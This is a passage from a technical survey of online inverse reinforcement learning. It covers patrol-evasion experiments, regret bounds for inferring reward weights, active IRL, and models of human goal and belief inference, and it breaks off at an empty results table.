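Here ρ is a small positive number. (The 2019 paper's algorithm reverses the inequality in the corresponding condition, which Arora (2023) corrects in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*.) Two similar sessions in a row could satisfy this rule by chance, so Arora recommends checking how much the log-likelihood varies over a longer window. Another rule ends learning when the inverse learning error stops falling, but computing that error requires the actor's true policy, so the rule is useful only in tests. In the patrol experiments, the observer learned until it ran out of trajectories.

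Arora and colleagues called I2RL the first formal framework for online IRL in 2018 and again in the journal version, *I2RL* (2020), although the 2019 paper calls it only "a formal framework". The claim is defensible only in a narrow sense, because formal analyses of particular online methods already existed. Arora notes that Jin and colleagues gave error bounds for their method, and that maximum margin planning, a 2006 method for imitating routes, had an online version whose total regret provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Arora sets maximum margin planning aside because it doesn't solve the IRL problem as Russell posed it.

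The new part of I2RL was a common template for online IRL methods. In this template, a session is one action in Jin and colleagues' method and one completed goal in Rhinehart and Kitani's DARKO. Batch IRL is the special case of a single session. The template makes the methods easier to compare, but it is so broad that it rules out very little, and it doesn't make any of them faster or more accurate.

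### Filling in the hidden steps

The simplest way to handle hidden steps is to ignore them, as Bogert and Doshi did in 2014. However, an observer that never sees a patroller turn around then has no evidence about how much the patroller values turning in one place rather than another. A later batch method, latent maximum-entropy IRL, instead estimates what happened out of sight. ("Latent" means hidden.) Where ordinary maximum-entropy IRL matches the observed feature counts, the latent version matches expected counts:

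φ̂ = average over trajectories of Σ P(Z | Y, θ) f(Y, Z)

Y is the visible part of a trajectory, Z is one possible way to complete it, and f(Y, Z) adds up the features of the completed trajectory, with later steps discounted. The sum runs over all possible completions. The probabilities depend on the weights θ, which the observer is still trying to find, so it alternates between filling in the hidden parts using its current weights and refitting the weights to the resulting feature counts, until the weights settle. This procedure, called expectation-maximisation, can settle on a poor solution, so the batch method tries several random starting weights.

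Suppose a patroller goes around a corner and comes back six steps later. It may have moved two cells, made two quarter turns and moved two cells back, for four moves. Or it may have moved one cell, made two quarter turns, moved back and stood still for two steps, for two moves. If the observer begins with a weight of 0 on moving, it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and counts three moves on average.

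In the visible part of the hallway, though, the patroller almost never stands still, so refitting raises the weight on moving. If the weight reaches 0.5, the longer walk becomes e¹, or 2.7, times as probable as the shorter one, and the expected number of moves rises to 3.46. If it settles at 1, the longer walk has a probability of 0.88 and the expected number of moves is 3.76. (The example ignores discounting and the weights on turning.) The observer has used what it saw in the hallway to infer what happened around the corner, which works only if the patroller has the same preferences in both places.

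The real calculation involves far more than two possibilities. With 80 hidden states and four actions, a crude upper limit on the number of ways to fill in five steps for a single patroller is 320⁵, or about 3 trillion. Bogert and Doshi therefore estimated the sum by sampling, repeatedly redrawing each hidden state and action given the steps around it. Sampling one patroller's state and action together, one time step at a time, worked best. Sampling larger groups of variables together took so long that many runs timed out. With the best sampler, the observer succeeded at least as often as one that ignored hidden steps, even though that one timed out slightly less often. Filling in the gaps can thus be worth the time if the sampling is fast enough.

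### A running average without the old data

The batch method fills in every trajectory again each time it refits the weights. Arora and colleagues' online version fills in only the new ones and adds them to the running average:

φ̂ ← (n φ̂ + m φ̂ₙₑᵥᵥ) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of old trajectories and m the number of new ones. Suppose the hidden stretches of the first four trajectories contained an average of 3.57 moves, and the expected number in the fifth is 3.76. The new average is (4 × 3.57 + 3.76) / 5, or 3.61. The observer stores 3.61 and the number 5, and discards the trajectory. In each session, the observer then refits the weights to the updated average, starting from the previous session's weights.

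If the observer sees everything, this average equals the one a batch method would compute. Under occlusion the two can differ, because the online observer never revises its old guesses. For example, the average of 3.57 might come from a first trajectory with 3 expected moves, which the observer filled in when it knew nothing, and three later ones with 3.76 each. A batch observer would go back and raise the first to 3.76, which would make the average 3.76. The early mistake matters less as data accumulate. After 20 trajectories, with all but the first at 3.76, the online average would be 3.72.

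Because the running average gives every trajectory equal weight, the observer would also be slow to notice if the patrollers adopted a new route.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Arora and colleagues proved that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls from one session to the next, as long as the observer has already seen many more trajectories than the new session adds. The result doesn't cover the first few sessions, when the estimate is likely to be worst.

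They also proved a probabilistic bound on the error. The log-likelihood of the visible behaviour under the true weights exceeds that under the learned weights by at most

2K (ε₁ + ε₂) / (1 − γ)

with probability at least

1 − 2K exp(−2nε₁²) − 2K exp(−2Nε₂²)

K is the number of features, n is the number of trajectories and N is the number of samples used to fill in the hidden steps. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ allow for errors in the feature averages from too few trajectories and too few samples, respectively. For the hallway, Arora and colleagues set K = 6, γ = 0.99, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05. The bound then holds with 80% probability after 239 trajectories, with 957 samples each time the observer fills in the hidden steps.

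This guarantee is very weak at these settings. It permits a gap in log-likelihood of 180, which is presumably an average per trajectory because it doesn't grow with the number of trajectories. But each trajectory in the experiments has only five steps. If the weights add up to 1, any two sets of weights differ by at most 10 in the log-likelihood they give to such a trajectory, so the bound doesn't rule out any weights. The guaranteed probability is also zero until the observer has seen about 130 trajectories, and in the experiments with two patrollers it had at most about 25.

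The proof also assumes that trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution. Arora and colleagues explain that this holds if every session starts from the same state and the actor's policy is fixed. Successive pieces of a continuous patrol don't meet this condition, because each begins where the last ended. Arora also assumes that the features are independent of one another, which is doubtful for a robot that can't turn and move forward in the same step. The reward also remains ambiguous, but this hardly matters for this task, since the observer only needs to predict where the patrollers will go.

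### Getting past the patrol

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the guarantees are. In a simulated hallway with 124 states, Arora and colleagues gave the batch observer all the trajectories at once and the online observer the same trajectories one per session. They repeated each condition 100 times and measured accuracy as the share of states in which the learned policy matched the patrollers' actual action.

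The online observer was slightly less accurate than the batch observer at first, perhaps because it didn't revise its early guesses, but their accuracy became similar as data accumulated. This was true whether they could see 30% or 70% of the patrol. The online observer learned faster, and its speed advantage rose to a factor of four as the number of trajectories grew. The batch observer had generally not converged by the time the online observer finished. Both took longer when they could see less, because they had more hidden steps to fill in.

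The online observer is faster partly because it starts each session with weights that are already nearly right. A variant that kept the feature averages but started each session with random weights took longer. The rest of the speedup presumably comes from filling in only the newest trajectory. Li and Burdick's per-action method needs far more planning than its batch counterpart, but online learning reduces the total computation here because the step that takes the most computation is reconstructing hidden behaviour, which the online observer doesn't have to repeat for old data.

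Faster learning led to more successful crossings. Arora and colleagues set time limits ranging from 110 seconds with a full view to 1,650 seconds with a 30% view. The batch observer timed out in more than half of runs when it could see little, and in 10% with a full view. The online observer timed out in fewer than 4% of runs at every level of visibility. With a full view, the online observer reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs, while the batch observer never exceeded 40% at any level.

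Timeouts explain only part of this difference. With a full view, the batch observer timed out at most 10 percentage points more often than the online one, but succeeded at least 25 points less often. Arora and colleagues say only that other factors play a secondary role. Slow inference may also make a run fail without causing a timeout, because an observer that finishes just before the deadline has less time to wait for a safe opening.

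Arora and colleagues also compared their method with an online version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains one neural network to imitate the actor and another to tell the imitation from the real behaviour. GAIL's accuracy peaked at 52% even with a full view. Under occlusion, it needed many more trajectories than I2RL to return to its own full-view accuracy. However, the comparison favours I2RL, which starts with six relevant features and has to learn only their weights, while GAIL had to train two networks on at most about 125 actions. The result therefore reflects I2RL's prior knowledge as well as the difference between inferring a reward and copying behaviour.

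Tests with real robots showed a similar pattern, with lower success rates. In the same hallway, with less than 30% of the patrol visible, the online observer's success rate came close to 40% and was consistently higher than the batch observer's. Arora also reports a test on a larger floor, where the observer could see only 18% of the patrol. After about 22 trajectories, or 110 actions, the online observer succeeded in up to 35% of runs, ten percentage points more than the batch observer. It timed out in fewer than 10% of runs, compared with more than 40% for the batch observer.

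The online observer still failed in most of the physical runs, but better inference would not necessarily prevent all of these failures, because even an observer that knows exactly how the patrollers behave may not find a safe moment to cross. In Bogert and Doshi's original simulations, an observer that watched for 350 seconds did as well as one that was given the patrollers' policies, yet their method's overall success rate did not exceed 60%.

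## How many mistakes an online observer must make

The error bound for the patrol task was too loose to rule out any weights. Tighter guarantees are available for the observer's regret. In each round, the observer predicts the actor's choice, sees the real one and updates. Its regret is the total reward the actor would have lost by following the predictions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a similar measure, the number of tasks in which an agent acting on a person's behalf surprises the person by acting worse than the person would have.

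### A vote among eight candidates

Suppose an observer has eight candidate reward functions, one of them correct, and the actor chooses between two actions in each round. Each candidate favours one of the two. The observer predicts the action that most candidates favour, sees what the actor does, then discards every candidate that favoured the other action. A wrong prediction therefore removes at least half of the candidates. At most four remain after the first mistake, two after the second and one after the third, so the observer makes at most three mistakes, however long it watches and even if an adversary picks the situations. With N candidates, the limit is log₂ N.

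This argument fails if a candidate can accept both actions as equally good. Suppose the correct candidate always accepts only "left". In each round, a different one of the other seven accepts only "right", and the rest accept both. The first vote is tied at seven each. If the observer predicts "right", it makes a mistake but can discard only the one candidate that rejected "left". The next vote is tied at six each, and if the observer breaks every tie the wrong way, it makes seven mistakes.

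Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, proved that a majority vote can make up to N − 1 mistakes and found a rule that restores the limit of log₂ N. They had in mind language models, which learn from one correct answer to a question that may have millions of correct answers. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the observer predicts the action with the most total weight. As before, the observer removes candidates that reject the actor's action, but it also doubles the weight of those that accept the actor's action and reject the observer's prediction. In the example, the correct candidate has a weight of 2 after the first mistake, so "left" wins the next vote by 7 to 6 and the observer makes no more mistakes.

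The rule works because the total weight never rises. Candidates that accept the actor's action but not the observer's double in weight, and those that accept the observer's action but not the actor's are removed. Because the observer's action won the vote, the weight removed is at least as large as the weight added. The total therefore stays at or below eight, so the correct candidate's weight can double at most three times.

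For the 2²⁵⁶ reward functions on a grid of 256 cells, the limit is 256 mistakes. This limit is useful only if the environment changes from round to round. In a fixed environment, an observer that repeated the first action it saw in each cell would also make at most 256 mistakes. The rule uses evidence very efficiently, but no computer could take a vote among 2²⁵⁶ reward functions.

A single slip by the actor would also eliminate the correct candidate for good. For actors that may slip, Joshi and colleagues use a softer update:

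weight ← weight × (1 + γ)^(loss from the prediction) × (1 − γ)^(loss from the actor's action)

Each loss is how far that action falls short of the best one according to the candidate, and γ here is a number between 0 and 1, not the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, a candidate that rejects the actor's action loses half its weight instead of all of it. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this rule assumes nothing about how the actor errs. After m demonstrations, the observer's average shortfall relative to the actor is of the order of

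√(Δ log N / m) + (log N) / m

where Δ is the actor's own average shortfall. With a perfect actor, twice as many demonstrations halve the bound. With an imperfect one, it eventually takes four times as many.

### From candidates to weights

Most reward functions in IRL have continuous weights instead of a list of candidates, but the same approach applies. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, a policy is worth w · μ(π), the weighted sum of its expected feature totals, if the reward is linear. Each map and starting point therefore offers the actor a set X of achievable feature totals, and an optimal actor picks the x in X with the highest w · x. Inferring w from a series of such choices is called online inverse linear optimization. The regret after T rounds is

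R = Σ w* · (xₜ − x̂ₜ)

where w* is the true weight vector, xₜ is the actor's choice and x̂ₜ is the best choice under the observer's current weights.

For example, a walker's reward is −1 for each minute of walking and −2 for each busy crossing. One route takes 10 minutes with one crossing, for a total of −12, and another takes 7 minutes with three crossings, for −13. The walker takes the first. An observer that assigns −1 to both minutes and crossings scores the routes at −11 and −10, predicts the second, and incurs a regret of 1. It can then add to its weights a multiple of the first route's features minus the second's, (3, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change from (−1, −1) to (−0.7, −1.2), and the observer now predicts the first route.

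This is gradient descent, and Bärmann and colleagues showed in 2017 that its regret grows at most in proportion to √T. The result assumes the observer knows X, which requires the transition probabilities, and sees the actor's feature totals exactly. When actions have uncertain outcomes, one trajectory gives only a noisy sample of those totals. The observer also has to solve the MDP in each round to find x̂ₜ.

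### Regret that stops growing

A wrong prediction gives the observer more information than gradient descent uses. The actor's choice is at least as good as the predicted one under the true weights, and no better under the observer's estimated weights. A plane therefore separates the true weights from the estimate, though either may lie on it. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea. In outline, the observer keeps the region of weights that fit every choice so far and predicts with the region's centroid. Each wrong prediction then removes more than a third of the region. The observer may never stop making mistakes, because there are always other weights close to the true ones, but its mistakes come to lose less reward. Total regret grows at most as d log T, where d is the number of features.

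The region gains one boundary each round, so memory and computation grow. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimated the work at d⁵T³ operations per round or more, for d features and T rounds. They achieved the same regret with an online Newton step, which keeps a d × d matrix instead of the region. With six features and 1,000 rounds, this reduces the work per round from about 8 trillion operations to a few hundred, ignoring constant factors and planning.

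These results assume fixed weights, bounded features and an actor that always chooses optimally. If the actor's choices fall short of the best by a total of Δ, a variant by Sakaue and colleagues has regret of order d log T + √(Δ d log T). This regret compares the predictions with the actor's own choices. No useful bound would exist for a comparison with the best possible choices, since an actor that always did nothing would reveal nothing about its preferences.

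A bound of order d log T still grows without limit as T increases, but two papers have removed the dependence on T. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, obtained a bound of order d log d for a restricted family of choice sets. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, obtained a bound of order d for any bounded choice sets by extending the doubling vote to many levels of precision at once. However, the number of candidates in that vote grows roughly as T to the power d. The winning action also need not be optimal for any single set of weights, so the observer gets predictions but no estimate of the reward.

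*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieved regret of order d with one planning problem and about d² further operations per round. Its observer does keep an estimate. Cogentic, a system of AI agents, found the paper's main result from a single prompt. Later the same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the bound to order √d, but its randomised method has no known practical running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then gave a deterministic, polynomial-time method whose regret stays below 13√d for any number of rounds.

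No observer can guarantee a total loss of lower order than √d. Suppose each of d rounds offers a choice between +1 and −1 on a feature that hasn't come up before, and each true weight is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. Earlier rounds give no information about the new feature's weight, so the observer is wrong half the time on average. Each error loses 2/√d in reward, so the expected total loss is √d.

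Gupta and colleagues' observer keeps an estimate of the weights and a matrix that records how much it has learned in each direction. It moves the estimate further in directions it has learned less about. Cai and colleagues' method only ever adds to this matrix, so each addition must be small, which makes the bound larger by a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues' observer cancels an addition once the estimate has moved far from its position at the time of the addition. The number of stored additions can grow with every round, but a variant keeps only about d log t of them after t rounds.

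The patrol task has six features, so the limit is 13√6, or about 32. If all feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, the largest possible error is 2, so the observer could make at most 15 errors of that size over an unlimited number of rounds. For actors that sometimes choose badly, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) proves a bound of order √d + d^(1/4) √D, where D is the total reward the actor loses through bad choices. The second term doubles when D quadruples.

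A limit on total regret doesn't show when the errors will come. An observer could predict perfectly for 1,000 rounds and then fail as soon as a sixth feature matters for the first time. Predicting the error rate requires an assumption about which situations arise. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, assumed that they come at random from a fixed distribution and that the actor never errs. They considered observers whose weights fit all T demonstrations. With probability 1 − β, the chance that the actor's next choice is not among the best under those weights is at most

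(2 / T) (d + log(1 / β))

With six features, 200 demonstrations and β = 0.05, this is 9%. Fatemi and colleagues also showed that the total regret of such observers can grow as d log(T / d). This doesn't contradict the bound of 13√d, because Gupta and colleagues' observer doesn't have to fit every past choice. Always fitting the whole record can therefore be worse in the long run than it seems.

### Guarantees for an unfinished trajectory

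In these results a round is a complete choice, such as a whole route. Liu and Zhu proved guarantees for an observer that sees the route one step at a time, using an in-trajectory method that adjusts the reward estimate after each action. This setting is harder to analyse because each state depends on the previous action, so the observations aren't independent. Liu and Zhu define regret by how well the observer explains the actions rather than by the reward lost, using the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for straying from the prior. For linear rewards, this regret grows at most as log T.

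For neural-network rewards, Liu and Zhu bound only the "local regret", which is small when the average slope of the past losses is close to zero. Even when the local regret is small, the estimate may have settled at a poor local optimum.

Both guarantees are weaker than they look, because the loss at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so later steps add almost nothing to the total. If the undiscounted losses are bounded, their discounted sum stays below a fixed limit however long the trajectory is. Regret would therefore level off even for an observer that never updated its estimate. The same is true of the local regret if the slopes are bounded. Liu and Zhu's experiment with the simulated runner is therefore better evidence than either guarantee that their observer learns.

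### Good predictions from the wrong reward

An observer can achieve low regret without ever identifying the true reward, w*. Cai and colleagues point out that, because of reward ambiguity, it can still recommend actions about as well as the actor does.

An example by Fatemi and colleagues shows how wrong the weights can be even when they fit every demonstration. An actor sets two dials, each between −1 and 1, in one of two situations. It always turns the first dial fully up, and it turns the second fully down in the first situation and fully up in the second. The features are the first setting, the second setting, and the second setting again but only in the second situation. The true weights are (1, −1, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) also fit every demonstration, because under them the second dial makes no difference and the actor's choice is one of many equally good ones. An observer that used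 these weights to set the dials could get the second one completely wrong.

Fatemi and colleagues avoid such ties by choosing weights from the interior of the region that fits the data. This helps with situations like those already seen, but it can't reveal a preference that has never affected the actor's choices, such as how a walker who has only used flat routes feels about hills.

### Choosing the situations

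An observer that can change the actor's surroundings can test such preferences. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a person walks through a maze towards a target that only the person knows, and the observer helps by unlocking doors. The observer commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the person plans a route with that policy in mind, so the observer in effect designs the maze by choosing which doors to unlock.

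If two possible targets lie off the same corridor, a walk down the corridor doesn't distinguish them, but unlocking a back door that leads more quickly to one of them does. After each episode, the observer keeps only the reward functions under which all the person's responses so far were optimal. For a person who makes mistakes, Kleine Büning and colleagues instead use Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann model. In experiments on random MDPs and mazes, the observer estimated the reward much better by choosing its policies this way than by watching in a fixed environment.

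A maze that reveals the target may not be the one that gets the person there fastest, so testing can reduce reward. Regret here is the reward that the pair loses compared with the observer's best policy, so it includes losses from experiments as well as from mistakes. An observer that only predicts doesn't have to trade reward for information.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The observer has a fixed list of environments with different transition probabilities, and its goal is to infer a reward that leads to good behaviour in all of them.

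It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should provide the most new information, based on how strongly the actor's best policy there would respond to a change in each reward weight. Potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable states can't be determined from one environment, but earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity.

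The reward lost in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list, but the limit on the first phase's length does. For environments outside the list, some error may remain forever. In experiments, the observer needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

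Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the actor plans optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If the observer assumes the wrong level of randomness, the guarantees hold only with an extra error proportional to how far the actor falls short of the assumed behaviour.

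## Inferring goals by imagining how a limited planner would act

The methods described so far assume that the actor can work out the best plan, even if it sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out. Real people also change their minds, act on false beliefs and fail to think ahead, yet others can often infer their goals. Psychologists have tested whether inverse planning explains this ability, and computer scientists have used the same idea to build systems that infer goals online.

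### Goals in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation paused before the dot reached its goal, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. They did this for 99 combinations of maze, path and stopping point.

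Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models of the observer. In all four, the observer uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the dot follows a Boltzmann policy and incurs a small penalty for each step until it reaches its goal. In the simplest model, the dot keeps one goal throughout. A second model allows a subgoal along the way, and a third gives the dot a fixed chance of changing its goal after every step. The fourth is a heuristic that uses only the latest step, as if the goal could change completely each time.

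The model with changing goals fitted best, with a correlation of 0.97 between its predictions and people's ratings. The heuristic reached 0.96, the subgoal model 0.93 and the fixed-goal model 0.82. The heuristic did nearly as well as the best model because the latest step is usually enough to tell where the dot is going.

The models' predictions differ mainly when the dot moves around a wall that has a gap. A dot heading for goal B would have gone through the gap, so people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps fitted both goals. The heuristic's ratings for A and B were about equal. If the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely.

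In the corridor from the introduction, an observer that assumes a fixed goal returns to even odds after one step left and one step right. Suppose instead that the actor has a 25% chance of drawing a new goal at random after each step. The step left still raises the probability of the left goal to 0.88, but the possible change of goal lowers it to 0.79 before the next step, and the step right then lowers it to 0.33. The heuristic observer forgets the first step and ends at 0.12. An observer that allows for changes of goal therefore discounts old evidence gradually, and it still needs to remember only one probability per goal.

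In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model again did best, at 0.95, and the heuristic reached 0.91. The fixed-goal and subgoal models scored below 0.6 because each gave the same answer for every point on a path.

Inverse planning thus predicts people's conclusions well in these mazes, but an online observer may also have to remember the agent's path and work out its possible goals. Participants didn't have to do either, because a line on the screen traced the dot's path and the instructions listed the goals.

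### A truck that isn't there

People also infer beliefs, which the maze models leave out because their actor can see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hungry student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, and the student can at first see only the nearer spot, where the Korean truck is parked. The student walks past it, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and returns to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find it around the corner, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

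The model that reproduces this inference replaces the MDP with a partially observable one, in which the actor sees only what is in its line of sight and updates its beliefs from what it sees. The observer considers many combinations of initial beliefs and desires, works out how an actor with each would behave, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the actor's path.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in scenarios like this one. Over 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlation for desires was 0.72, and the model failed to predict the belief ratings. With no penalty for walking, the correlations were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A set of motion cues with ten fitted weights predicted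 beliefs about as well as the full model, at 0.77, but desires less well, at 0.62.

A second experiment hid the food carts from the participants, who had to infer the carts' locations from the actor's search. This time the full model scored 0.91 and the motion cues 0.61, even though the cues now had 48 fitted weights. Simple cues may therefore be enough for some judgements, but they need refitting for each new task, while the inverse-planning model needed little change.

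Baker and colleagues present the 2017 model as an account of what people compute, not of the steps they take, so these results don't show that human inference is slow or that it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate. The researchers note that considering every combination of belief and desire at once might be intractable in more complex settings. People might instead assume some beliefs, infer the desires, and then use the desires to revise the beliefs.

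### The case for theory of mind as IRL

Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019), argues that research on theory of mind and research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) study the same problem. People predict what someone will do by simulating a planner with the beliefs and desires they attribute to that person, and they infer those beliefs and desires by running the simulation in reverse. Both people and IRL observers can handle ambiguity by keeping several explanations and weighting them.

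The main practical obstacle is again computation. Neural networks can do the inference quickly once trained, but a leading one needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. Jara-Ettinger calculates that an infant learning the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day. A possible compromise is to use a network to quickly generate a few candidate mental states, then refine them with a planning model.

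Jara-Ettinger also describes several ways in which human inference differs from IRL. When someone sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, an onlooker infers only that the person didn't know about the wine. A typical IRL model that includes beliefs would have to represent how probable the person thinks every possible state of the world is. People seem to avoid this by assuming that others' beliefs are roughly the same as their own, and then looking for the important exceptions.

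Human desires also have more structure than a table of rewards. A person may like coffee only after eating, or like both coffee and milk but not together. A reward function can assign a number to each of these situations, but we can't tell from the numbers why the person has these preferences or what they will want in a new situation.

When the actor is limited, the most important difference between IRL and human theory of mind is that IRL usually assumes everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way. People know that others forget things, get impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards, and they learn how particular people think. Jara-Ettinger suggests that theory of mind may work well because it only approximates how people choose. If so, a human-like observer could need less computation than one that solves the actor's whole planning problem.

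### An actor that plans a little at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an observer on this principle in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The observer models the actor as making a short plan, carrying it out, and then planning again from the point it has reached. They say this greatly reduces computation and better reflects how people understand each other. If so, the method is a counterexample to the supposed trade-off between efficient and human-like inference.

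Each time the imagined actor plans, it draws a random search budget η, the number of states it will examine before it stops. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. With the settings in most of the experiments, the actor has a 95% chance of continuing after each state and gives up at the second failure, so

P(η = n) = (n + 1) × 0.05² × 0.95ⁿ

The imagined actor examines an average of 38 states per search. It usually thinks for a moderate time, but in about 10% of searches it examines fewer than ten states and acts almost without thinking. It rarely plans far ahead, examining 100 or more states in about 4% of searches.

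The search is a randomised version of A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising states first. For a goal g, it estimates the total cost of a plan through state s as

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of reaches s from the start of the search and h(s, g) is a rough estimate, called a heuristic, of the distance left to the goal. In a maze, h may simply count the squares between s and the goal, ignoring walls. The usual A* always continues from the state with the lowest f. Here, the chance of continuing from s is proportional to exp(−f(s, g) / τ), where τ sets the amount of noise. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state whose estimated cost is one step lower is about 22,000 times as likely to be next. At 0.5, it is only 7.4 times as likely.

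When the budget runs out, the actor adopts the path to the state it selected last, even if that path stops well short of the goal. It follows this partial plan and searches again only when the plan ends or it reaches a state the plan doesn't include. Unlike a Boltzmann actor, it carries out its plan exactly, so the noise is in the planning and the plan itself may be poor.

### Weighted guesses about goals and plans

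The observer estimates the probability of each goal using a set of hypotheses, a technique known as sequential Monte Carlo or particle filtering. It can't calculate the probabilities exactly, because it would have to consider every plan the actor might have made. Each hypothesis consists of a possible goal, a partial plan for reaching it, and a weight. In the main experiments, the observer starts with ten equally weighted hypotheses for each goal.

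After each action, the observer moves every hypothesis forward one step. If a hypothesis already has a plan that covers the step, this takes almost no computation. Otherwise, the observer draws a new budget, runs a short search and adds the result to the plan. The observer then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation given the hypothesis's prediction. The probability of a goal is the total weight of its hypotheses divided by the total weight of all hypotheses.

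The observer does not immediately reject a hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction, because it allows for errors in what it sees. It assumes that errors in position are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A prediction that is one square off therefore reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, relative to one that is exactly right. A few steps are often enough to single out one goal, but the observer may drop the correct goal if none of its ten sampled plans resembles the actor's.

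To prevent this, the observer can replace hypotheses of low weight with copies of better ones and then vary the copies. Some variations switch to a goal near the actor's present position, which can bring back a goal the observer had dropped. Others go back to roughly where the predicted path left the real one and plan again from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these variations rejuvenation. They found rejuvenation necessary for very poor or failed plans, but also hard to tune and sometimes slow, because it requires more planning.

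This observer is online in a stronger sense than a Bayesian observer that computes every goal's Q-values before the actor moves. It plans for distant parts of the world only when the actor might be about to reach them, and it never plans for parts that the actor doesn't enter under any hypothesis.

### Recognising a goal that is out of reach

The clearest benefit of this approach is that the observer can recognise a goal that the actor has made unreachable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with doors, three coloured gems, and keys that each open one door and then disappear. In one test, the actor picks up a key but ignores two others at the bottom of the maze, which it needs to reach the blue gem. At step 19 it turns towards the first door on the way to the gem, and at step 21 it uses its only key to open that door, after which it can't reach any of the gems.

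One hypothesis is that the actor wants the blue gem and searches only briefly. The heuristic ignores doors, so the squares beyond the first door look promising because they are close to the gem. If the search budget runs out before the search reveals that another key is needed, the actor will plan to open the first door, which is what it does. A short search for the red or yellow gem would be much less likely to produce the same move, so the observer gives more weight to the blue gem. It identifies the blue gem as the goal at step 19, before the mistake, and keeps that inference afterwards because it judges the goal by the plan the actor could have made, not by whether the plan can still succeed.

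Bayesian IRL wrongly favoured the red gem, and the probabilities it assigned to each goal stopped changing once the actor had wasted the key. No gem was then reachable, so every action had the same value for every goal, and further actions gave no information about the goal.

Plan recognition, an older approach from AI planning, failed differently. For each goal, it finds the shortest complete plan that begins with the actions seen so far, and compares its length with that of the best plan from the start:

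P(goal | actions) ∝ exp(−β × extra steps)

At β = 1, a ten-step detour makes a goal about 22,000 times less probable. This measure assumes that some plan still leads to the goal. After the actor wasted the key, no plan led to any of the three gems, so the method assigned them equal probabilities. In another failed plan, the yellow gem was still available, and the method wrongly inferred that the actor wanted it.

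A robot designed to help people has to infer their goals correctly even when they make mistakes. It might fetch the missing key for a person who wants the blue gem, but not if it infers from the person's mistake that they never wanted the gem.

### Accuracy, time and agreement with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. The taxi task, in which a driver carries a passenger across a grid, has only 125 states. The gem maze and a task of stacking lettered blocks into words each have about 100,000 states. The last task, with about 10³⁰ states, is to recognise which of 20 combinations of attacks an intruder is making on a group of computer servers.

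Value iteration, the repeated sweeps that Bayesian IRL needs, is impossible on this last task, so the Bayesian observer updated the values of 250,000 randomly chosen states instead. A second version was given advance information about which states the actors would visit. No real observer could have this information, but the version shows how well the Boltzmann model does when its values are accurate for those states.

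The table gives results for imperfect actors. Accuracy is how often a method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and time is the average seconds per action, including the initial planning.

| Task (number of goals) | Limited planner | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, told the states | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
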